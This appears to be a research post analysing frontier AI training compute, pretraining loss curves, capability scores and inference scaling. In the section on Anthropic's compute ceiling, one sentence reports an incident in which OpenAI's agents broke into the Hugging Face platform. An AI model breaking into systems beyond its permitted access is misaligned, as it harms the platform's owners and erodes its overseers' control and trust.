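Up to GPT-4, each whole-numbered GPT used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 broke the pattern and very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI has measured GPT-5's training run, so Epoch bases its conclusion on what OpenAI would have gained from each use of its compute.

According to Epoch AI, reasoning techniques from about September 2024 let developers triple post-training compute and gain at least as much as from tripling pretraining compute. Tripling post-training was far cheaper because it used about a hundredth as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques allowed about ten times less pretraining for the same performance. For example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the result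 with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough figure that is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. The $200 million is illustrative, since Epoch AI expects in the same article that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million.

That explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, or run them on a smaller model until total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI argues that RL wasn't ready for that scale. Bigger models need more time and compute for every trial in an RL environment, and good tasks take time to design and collect. OpenAI had little time, because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. A smaller model is also cheaper to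 serve, but Epoch AI gives this less weight because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

Whether GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 depends on RL's share. Suppose GPT-5 started from a pretraining run the size of GPT-4o's, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would be 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP if RL used a tenth as much compute as pretraining, about 5 × 10^25 if it used a third as much, and 1.1 × 10^26 if it used twice as much. The last figure is well above the benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5 and about equal to the low end of the range estimated from its cluster. So the claim that GPT-5 used less is fairly safe if GPT-4.5 used several times 10^26 FLOP, and shakier if the benchmark-based figure is right. Epoch AI notes that a larger model may write training data for a smaller one. If GPT-4.5 did that for GPT-5, including GPT-4.5's training compute in GPT-5's total would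 reverse the order.

A shortage of chips also held back pretraining. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If GPT-5 had continued the earlier trend in training compute, it would have needed 10^27 FLOP. Josh You estimated that this would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and a 90-day run at 35% of peak speed would take about 370,000 H100s. OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments, and Josh You said that using half of its GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

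GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs grew fivefold a year over the same period, but they did not always produce the best models.

### Has GPT-6 reversed it?

Epoch AI also forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, because RL can grow quickly without adding much to total training compute only while it is a small share of the run. If RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the first tenfold increase adds 9% to the whole run, the second adds 82%, and the third adds 450%. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining to parity in eight months. OpenAI and Anthropic said in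 early 2025 that they could not sustain their rate of RL growth for more than one or two years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). After that, any further growth in RL requires more total training compute.

OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models without publishing their compute, so Epoch AI's forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, which makes a larger run easier to afford. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in early 2026. A larger run would produce that, but so would better methods, and Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic have also kept pretraining existing models, which lowers loss without a new run from scratch. In Transformer's article, Josh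 You expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. GPT-6 could meet Epoch AI's forecast and still use far less compute than that.

### Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2

Grok 4 is the clearest case of a developer bringing RL up to the scale of pretraining. Transformer reports that some observers put its training run at 10^27 FLOP and others closer to 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 3's training used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If Grok 4's pretraining used as much, an equal amount of RL would bring the total to 9.2 × 10^26, close to the higher estimate.

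That sum assumes xAI was comparing FLOP. If it was comparing GPU-hours, the total would be lower because RL has lower utilisation. If pretraining ran at 25% of peak and RL at 1 to 20%, equal GPU-hours would mean RL used only 4 to 80% as many FLOP as pretraining, for a total of 4.8 × 10^26 to 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

DeepSeek's "more than 10%" is a share of cost, so the same caution applies. If pretraining used about as many GPU-hours as it had for DeepSeek-V3 (2.66 million), the post-training budget was above 266,000 GPU-hours. That is at least 1.8 times what DeepSeek used for everything after pretraining for R1. The increase is modest next to xAI's, and DeepSeek has far fewer chips. Two developers that both trained reasoning models in 2025 may have differed tenfold in the share of their budget that went to RL, so a single industry-wide figure for that year would mean little.

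### Anthropic's ceiling

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 FLOP, with some using far less. McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute. McCandlish later clarified, backslashN reports, that the figure includes RL, so it is an upper limit on these models' pretraining and RL compute combined.

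Nesov focuses on the word "most" in the statement, which he reads as allowing larger totals for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable line, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. He thinks the models under the ceiling probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. Todd had already suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump in ability from Opus to Mythos.

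The disclosure forced Nesov to lower his own numbers, and the revision shows what such estimates are made of. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule (six operations per parameter per token) that comes to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

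If that guess is right, the ceiling leaves at most 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP for everything after pretraining, so RL on these models took no more than about 37% of pretraining compute. The bound depends on the guess, and any continued pretraining between versions would also count toward the 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Still, this is one of the few ways to estimate how much compute Anthropic used for RL.

Nesov also points out that Anthropic doesn't specify the precision of the operations in its figure. Chips usually perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin generation performs them 4.4 times as fast, so two runs with the same FLOP count can take very different amounts of chip time. For Fable 5, he assumes 3 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. He guesses that Fable 5.2 is the same base model with more training, and that a pretraining run Anthropic has postponed until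 January 2027 would be the first larger one, at perhaps 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

McCandlish concluded from the low totals that the regulatory threshold should be lower. Anthropic had supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting threshold in California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. IT之家 also reports him saying that relying on the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into that model-sharing platform, outside regulation. Taken literally, this implies that the OpenAI models involved also stayed under 10^26. But McCandlish said in the same statement that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so his remark is weak evidence about OpenAI.

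### Final runs and everything else

All the figures so far describe final training runs, which take a minority of research compute. Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 spending from press accounts of documents that investors had seen:

| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Spending | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other research | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
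| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The $5 billion of research and development in the first two rows combines $3 billion for training with an estimated $2 billion for OpenAI's research compute. OpenAI reported $1 billion of research compute, with the cost spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual spending in 2024 $2 billion. If the period were four years, the actual spending would be $4 billion and the research and development total would be $7 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

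GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the half-billion dollars spent on final training runs. At Epoch AI's assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, it would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a geometric midpoint of about $390 million. The RL that turned GPT-4o into the early reasoning models used 1 to 30% of a base model's compute. It cost far less than GPT-4.5 and was a small part of a budget spent mostly on experiments.

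OpenAI's spending on research and development compute nearly doubled in 2025 to about $9 billion, according to projections that Epoch AI calls quite uncertain. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but the total compute used to develop it was probably larger, so comparing only final runs would suggest that OpenAI was scaling down. Part of the extra money paid for research into how to do RL. Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, has said that in pretraining, too, a lab makes sure the algorithm is right before it commits to a large run.

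Anthropic's compute spending appears to be split in similar proportions. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 35% of peak takes about 80 million GPU-hours, or $160 million at $2 an hour, so the 2025 training budget would have paid for about 25 such runs, or fewer if some of it went to RL, which uses chips less efficiently. Spending has since grown much faster than the size of published training runs. Josh You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, though the 2026 figure includes serving far more customers.

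In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish how it divides its research and development compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would let outsiders follow the company's progress. Anthropic chose it because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). In the week of July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of this compute and AI-driven research about 12% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). These shares classify the work by its purpose and by who does it, so they can't be turned into a split between pretraining, RL and experiments, though Anthropic presumably has that split.

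Denain and Wu used MiniMax and Z.ai to test whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, spent $141 million on research compute over a year. The share it put into final runs was more than twice OpenAI's, but about 40% of that final-run compute went into its Hailuo video models. Without Hailuo, the share drops to 12.2%, about the same as at Z.ai, which spent $216 million. Denain and Wu also warn that all these shares are in dollars. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, between jobs and after failures, so final runs would make up a larger share if measured in FLOP.

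## How much did models improve while their pretraining barely changed?

Pretraining loss measures the result of pretraining, while FLOP counts measure the compute used and are mostly guesses for recent models. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their losses secret until Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on November 22, 2026 and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's on December 4. For long stretches of 2024 and 2025 the loss hardly changed, yet the released models improved a great deal. Those stretches amount to a natural experiment, because pretraining stayed nearly constant while the other inputs changed.

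### The two loss curves

OpenAI's curve covers 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, each tested on the same held-out sample of code from OpenAI's own codebase. 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the chocolate example, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on average (a geometric mean) and GPT-4 about 40%.

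After GPT-4, the loss curve is nearly flat for almost three years. Cotra and Denain fit a decline of 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone is about as large as that rate implies for the whole period. As thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's, and only the larger GPT-4.5, at 0.876, was clearly below the others. Loss began to fall faster in early 2026.

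In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining over the previous two years. GPT-4.5 does not fit this account easily. But GPT-5.2's higher loss suggests that OpenAI did not build it on GPT-4.5's base model. This is consistent with Epoch AI's view that the company spent 2025 on post-training smaller models.

Anthropic's loss curve starts in March 2023 with Claude 1, at 0.313. Claude 3 Opus reached 0.295 in early 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.279 that June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss then stayed at 0.279 for two more Sonnet models before falling again by mid-2025. Anthropic's pretraining therefore improved more steadily than OpenAI's before 2026. METR also notes this difference, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*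 (2026).

Claude's loss of 0.279 and GPT-4o's 0.904 don't show which model predicts text better. Each company measures loss on its own code, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains, and repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code. The units may also differ. A loss per character would be several times smaller than a loss per token on the same file, because a token usually covers several characters. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Even percentage falls are hard to interpret, because some of each loss comes from unpredictability in the text that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much.

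### Same loss, higher scores

Kaplan set the loss figures beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss (own company's scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
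| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The score rose by 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, while loss fell by 0.002. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they did when Epoch AI launched its index, the rise equals more than four doublings.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough idea of how much the 0.002 fall in loss could have contributed. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its score is 10 points higher. At that rate, a fall of 0.002 would add about 0.7 points, or 3% of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Not everyone would accept GPT-4.5 as a fair guide to how much lower loss raises scores, but even if the true rate were five times higher, the share would be only about 16%.

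The Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. They gained 10.5 points in eight months with no measurable change in loss. About 3 of those points came with an upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commonly called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and the other 7.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which added a long chain of thought. Claude 3.7 was not an especially large run either. In a correction quoted by the blogger Willison, Anthropic put the training cost in the tens of millions of dollars and said the model did not belong in the 10^26 FLOP class.

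Epoch AI's public index provides an outside check on Anthropic's scores. It gives GPT-4o 128.8, o1 142.7 and o3 147.1, so the gain from GPT-4o to o3 is about 18 points, compared with 22 on Anthropic's index. Anthropic's 149 for o3 is slightly above Epoch AI's 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the upper end. Anthropic's mix would favour models with a lot of RL on coding. Anthropic also tested Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's models at their public ones, so its scores are more reliable for comparing models from the same company than for comparing Claude with OpenAI's models.

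Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability, not an upper bound. A developer with a good base model can count on a certain level of ability, but how much further the model gets depends on what happens after pretraining. Kaplan raised the point as an objection to Pachocki's proposal for common limits based partly on loss. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which is 12 points stronger.

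### Could the loss figures be misleading?

The experiment only works if loss was really flat, and there are several reasons to doubt small differences in it. One is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary called cl100k, while GPT-4o uses a larger one, o200k. Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for this. The concern is well founded, because changing the vocabulary size is enough to change perplexity, as Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, so scores on different vocabularies are not comparable.

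A larger vocabulary usually splits the same file into fewer tokens, which raises the average loss per token even if the model predicts the file equally well. If GPT-4 splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91, its total loss is 910. A model with the same total but only 950 tokens averages 0.958. Even 1% fewer tokens would add 0.009 to the average, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the curve understates how much its pretraining improved after GPT-4, and GPT-5.2 may have had a better base model than its loss suggests. The comparison of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 should be unaffected, because all four came after the switch and probably share a vocabulary.

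OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the sample contained 100,000 tokens, chance would make the average uncertain by about 0.005, more than twice the gap between o1 and o3. Testing every model on the same files removes part of this error, since an easy file is easy for all of them. So o3's 0.902 is best read as about the same as GPT-4o's result, while the gap of 0.028 to GPT-4.5 is probably too large to be due to chance.

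The result also depends on which text is used to measure loss. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared their own small models on benchmark questions rather than by loss on a fixed dataset, because the models had trained on different data. The same problem applies here. A developer that puts more code into its training mix will probably get a lower loss on code without improving the model in other respects, and Raschka lists the share of code among the things laboratories adjust. Loss on code can also understate progress. GPT-4o learned to handle images and audio, which a test on OpenAI's code would not measure.

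Kaplan lists other choices that change loss with little effect on the finished model, such as how the developer lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at the end of pretraining. He worried that companies would use these choices to game a future limit. Neither company faced a limit in 2024, but ordinary differences in training recipes could still change loss by a few thousandths.

Toby Ord, whose estimate of RL's inefficiency appears earlier, worries more broadly that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. For instance, if the held-out code used libraries or conventions that only recent training data covers, newer models would look better for reasons unrelated to their general ability. Such an artefact matters more for the steep part of the curve in 2026 than for the flat part. It would have to hide real progress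 in 2024 to undermine the same-loss comparison.

Anthropic's data make that less likely. Its three Sonnets also improved at constant loss, and because Anthropic used its own code and measurements, a fault in OpenAI's sample can't explain their gains.

### What came after pretraining

The evidence is fairly strong that most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3, and from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, came from work done after pretraining, but it does not show which part of that work was responsible. AECI and ECI do not limit how many tokens a model can write before it answers, so o3's score reflects both its RL and its long chain of thought. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledges that chain of thought can greatly raise performance without lowering perplexity.

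When OpenAI released o3, it said it had pushed "an additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and reasoning at inference, compared with earlier work. The 6.5-point gain from o1 to o3 therefore comes from two tenfold increases, and their effects can't be separated using the scores alone. According to Epoch AI, the same problem applied across the industry, because heavier RL, more inference compute and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months.

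Two models with the same loss can also have different base models. OpenAI has never published which base model each of its reasoning models uses. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives a best guess and lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as recent base models, so o3 could have started from something newer than GPT-4o. TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show interview, reports an outside estimate that o3 is smaller than GPT-4.

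If that estimate is right, pretraining did improve over this period, because OpenAI learned to match or slightly beat GPT-4's loss with a smaller network. By the 2N rule, a network with half the active parameters needs half the compute to generate each token. With the same compute, a developer can therefore run twice as many rollouts during RL and give users chains of thought twice as long. Some of the apparent gains from RL may have depended on base models that take less compute to run. I would not put a number on this, since neither company has published the figures needed to estimate it.

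Pachocki would probably object to the phrase "came after pretraining". In his account, models could use chain-of-thought reasoning effectively once their loss reached about 0.91, and that ability led directly to OpenAI's reasoning models. On this view, GPT-4's pretraining made the gains of 2024 and 2025 possible, and RL realized them. The numbers above are compatible with this, since they compare models at a fixed loss and don't show what RL would have achieved on a much weaker base.

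### What did GPT-4.5 show?

GPT-4.5 is the only model between GPT-4 and the end of 2025 with which OpenAI clearly lowered its pretraining loss, and people have drawn opposite lessons from it. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". Many people understood it as a tenfold increase in pretraining over GPT-4, yet it scored below o1, which had a worse base model. By Lockwood's figures, OpenAI also charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for its output tokens.

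The loss figures don't confirm his view, because they can't show whether the scaling law failed or held. By the 2020 law described earlier, ten times the compute should reduce loss by 11%, and GPT-4.5's loss is less than 4% below GPT-4's. But that calculation assumes that a perfect model would have a loss of zero. If 0.60 of the loss on OpenAI's code is irreducible, GPT-4 has only 0.31 left to remove. Reducing that by 11%, or 0.034, gives a predicted loss of 0.876 for GPT-4.5, which is exactly what OpenAI measured. I chose 0.60 to make the numbers match, and the true floor is unknown. The change of tokenizer also makes the comparison less reliable, and GPT-4.5 may not have used ten times GPT-4's compute, since the estimates in the previous section range from 3 to more than 20 times.

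Defenders of GPT-4.5 say its critics had the wrong expectations. TBPN Digest reports that Jack Clark and a collaborator plotted the model's benchmark results against a curve in which scores rise with the logarithm of compute. The results were close to the curve, a little better in some areas and a little worse in others. On such a curve, ten times the compute does not bring a tenfold improvement in scores.

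They also say that the comparison with o1 and o3 is unfair, which I think is the more important point. GPT-4.5 never had the RL that made those models strong. A comment on tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* adds that post-training has become more effective with each generation, and perhaps more focused on the tests that people use to compare models, so outsiders can hardly judge pretraining without access to the base models themselves. Arranging the AECI scores by loss and by reasoning training makes the gap in the evidence plain:

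| | No long reasoning training | Long reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | GPT-4o: 127 | o3: 149 |
| Loss of 0.876 | GPT-4.5: 137 | No model |

The left-hand column, the fairest available test of the larger pretraining run, shows a gain of 10 points, about two doublings of the time horizon. That is a real improvement, but OpenAI also had nine more months to refine its fine-tuning, which would inflate the gain. If the gains from pretraining and RL simply added up, a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would have scored about 159. It would have scored higher if RL works better on a stronger base model, and lower if RL mostly teaches what a larger pretraining run also teaches.

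OpenAI's decision not to release a model made by applying RL to GPT-4.5 is some evidence that the company didn't think GPT-4.5 was a much better starting point. But Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller size to the cost of RL on a larger model and a shortage of time, and those reasons are enough to explain the decision. Lockwood has good grounds for saying that GPT-4.5 wasn't worth its price in early 2025, when RL on a smaller model gave more than twice the gain in score, but this doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working.

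GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in spring 2026, has a loss close to GPT-4.5's and comes closest to filling the empty cell. But OpenAI had another year of experience with RL by then, so the model's score would reflect both the better base model and better post-training.

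## How much of the gain comes from letting models think longer?

Part of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index would disappear if o3 had to answer as briefly as GPT-4o. The size of that part matters because a developer pays for training once, while a long chain of thought costs money every time a model writes one.

### How extra tokens raise a score

The simplest use of extra tokens is a longer chain of thought. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, can also use them to run its code, read the error message and try again. On long jobs, the record of its work outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Software then replaces the older part with a summary so the agent can continue.

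The same tokens can instead go into several separate attempts at one problem. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, independently each time. If a program can check the answers, one correct attempt is enough, and five attempts include at least one 83% of the time. Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer, which works less well. A model that is right on 60% of attempts will have a correct majority among five attempts 68% of the time. If it is right on only 30%, and its wrong attempts all agree, that falls to 16%, because voting favors the answer the model gives most often.

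*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such methods help. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. A model could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved.

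Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks. Larger budgets helped a lot on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects). AISI's summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work.

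The scores with feedback overstate what most users would get, because the model can keep guessing until the grader confirms a correct answer. Few users could provide that feedback, since they would need to know the answer already. Programming is a partial exception because a test suite can check the model's attempts. The FrontierMath result is also based on only 12 problems.

### Why charts of these gains use a logarithmic axis

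Charts of inference scaling usually plot the score on a linear axis against tokens on a logarithmic one. A straight line on these charts means that every doubling of tokens adds the same number of points. If a 30-fold increase in tokens adds 28 percentage points, each doubling adds about 5.7. Going from 15,000 to 30,000 tokens then adds no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes 15 times as many extra tokens. If the token axis were linear, the same data would form a curve that flattens early.

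In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), Ord explained how such charts can mislead. The line looks like steady progress, but the cost grows exponentially along it. It also can't stay straight forever, because no score can pass 100%.

One likely reason for the pattern is that tasks vary widely in how much work they need. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each task with the time a skilled person would take. The token count rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. If a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly from minutes to days on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in the token budget puts the same number of additional tasks within reach. The exponent is rough, and AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long one millions,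 which is a steeper rise than even a power of 1.0 would give.

### Ord's split

In an October 2025 essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord tried to measure how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from longer answers. The calculation needs both a reasoning model and the model it was built from, and outsiders rarely have both. Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that it was built from Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

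Ord used data from Epoch AI that show how each model's benchmark score varies with the number of output tokens. Claude 3.7's scores at different thinking budgets lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Ord extended that line back to the number of tokens that Claude 3.6 used and compared the two models there. He calls the vertical gap between them the RL boost, meaning the improvement at an equal number of tokens. The remaining gain, up to Claude 3.7's best score, comes from using more tokens.

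| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (percentage points) | Gain from more tokens (percentage points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for a school mathematics contest) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.6's on MATH level 5, and more than ten times as many on GPQA Diamond, and cost proportionally more. Ord is slightly skeptical of the 92% figure because scores near the floor or ceiling should follow an S-shaped curve, not a line. He reports that with any such curve, the gain at equal tokens is still much the smaller part of the total.

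Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier estimated the split at about half and half. They relied on the fact that a reasoning model beats its predecessor even with thinking turned off. But as they noted, Claude 3.7 with thinking off still wrote about twice as many tokens as Claude 3.6. On the MATH line, one doubling of tokens adds almost as much as the whole RL boost, so RL would account for about 12 of the 34 points under their method, compared with 6 under Ord's. Ord's correction is sound and explains much of the disagreement.

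Ord's choice of models also holds up fairly well. Anthropic's loss figures, published a year later, are identical for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, so a better pretraining run probably doesn't explain the difference. Ord calls Claude 3.6 the "base model", but it had already gone through ordinary post-training, including whatever RL Anthropic used at the time. His split therefore covers the step from a normal chat model to a reasoning model, on two mathematics tests and one science test, at one company. He suggests checking other companies' models next.

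### Who gets credit for the second part?

The 28-point gain on MATH came from extra tokens, but Claude 3.7 could use those tokens productively because RL had trained it to, as Ord says. Separating the two effects would require knowing how Claude 3.6 would have scored if it had also written 30 times as much, and Ord's charts don't include that measurement.

The Shapley method that Ho and colleagues used shows how much the tokens' share depends on the missing number, which is how much extra tokens would have helped Claude 3.6. Here the method averages over two orders, adding RL first or adding tokens first. If extra tokens would have helped Claude 3.6 as much as they helped Claude 3.7, the order makes no difference and Ord's shares are unchanged. If they would not have helped Claude 3.6 at all, tokens add 28 points when they come second and zero when they come first, for an average of 14 of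 the 34 points, or 41%. By the same reasoning, the tokens' share would drop to 31% on GPQA Diamond and 46% on the AIME papers, half of Ord's figures.

The true share probably lies somewhere between these estimates. Voting over many attempts or asking Claude 3.6 to check its work would have helped it somewhat, but it is hard to believe that either would have added 45 points on a mathematics contest. Claude 3.7 scores 7.6 points above Claude 3.6 on Anthropic's index. If the shares from these three tests carried over to that index, which is a big assumption, extra tokens would account for 2.4 to 7 of those points.

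So Ord's percentages are better read as the share of the improvement a user loses by not paying for the extra tokens. The 82% figure can be taken at face value on that reading, but the percentages are a poor measure of what caused the improvement.

The link to training may also be weakening. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, separates gains that stop at the largest amount of compute per task used in training from gains that continue beyond it. He calls the ability to keep improving past that point compute extrapolation, and considers it a more recent development that laboratories are still mastering. With a model that has this ability, a customer with a large budget can reach results that never occurred during training.

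### Do models also improve at a fixed budget?

Ord was partly responding to two critics. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had objected that RL makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You of Epoch AI had argued that the jump in token budgets happened only once, and that further gains would come from more RL.

Ord's charts are good evidence against Hendrycks for one pair of models, where the gain at equal tokens was real but only 4 to 9 points. They are little help in judging You's claim, which is about changes from one reasoning model to the next. Ord acknowledges this gap. He would like to know how ten times more RL shifts the line, but notes that outsiders can't isolate this effect from public releases because each new model also includes its developer's other improvements.

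Later releases have improved a lot at fixed token budgets, whatever the cause. AISI earlier estimated that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of cybersecurity task that the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. But models under the same cap may use different numbers of tokens. If an older model stops making progress after 300,000 tokens while a newer one keeps making progress up to the limit, part of the improvement comes from the newer model's ability to use more tokens.

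The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, found a similar pattern in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which compares models by training compute. Models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget, and every generation's scores level off past a certain number of tokens. Extra inference can therefore make up for less training only up to a point, and a developer that cuts training compute tenfold needs roughly 25 times as much inference to compensate.

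Larger token budgets help newer models more. At the mid-2026 frontier, raising AISI's cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks that models could complete from about 2 hours to about 14. For one slightly older model, the same change increased it from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Among models released over the preceding year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Tests with a small, fixed budget will therefore understate progress by more each year. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

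The evidence supports both critics better than it did in October 2025, because models keep improving at fixed inference budgets and also keep benefiting from larger ones.

### Does thinking longer stay expensive?

The cost of training a model is spread over all its users, but the cost of inference grows with use. If each answer takes 30 times as many tokens, a developer with twice as many customers pays twice as much for those tokens. In a February 2026 essay, Ord asked whether the cost of AI agents' work was rising as fast as the length of the tasks they could do, which METR's well-known chart doesn't show. He estimated that over the seven years of METR's time-horizon data, the number of parameters in the models had grown 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. If every parameter were active, that would be 400 million times as much computation per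 task.

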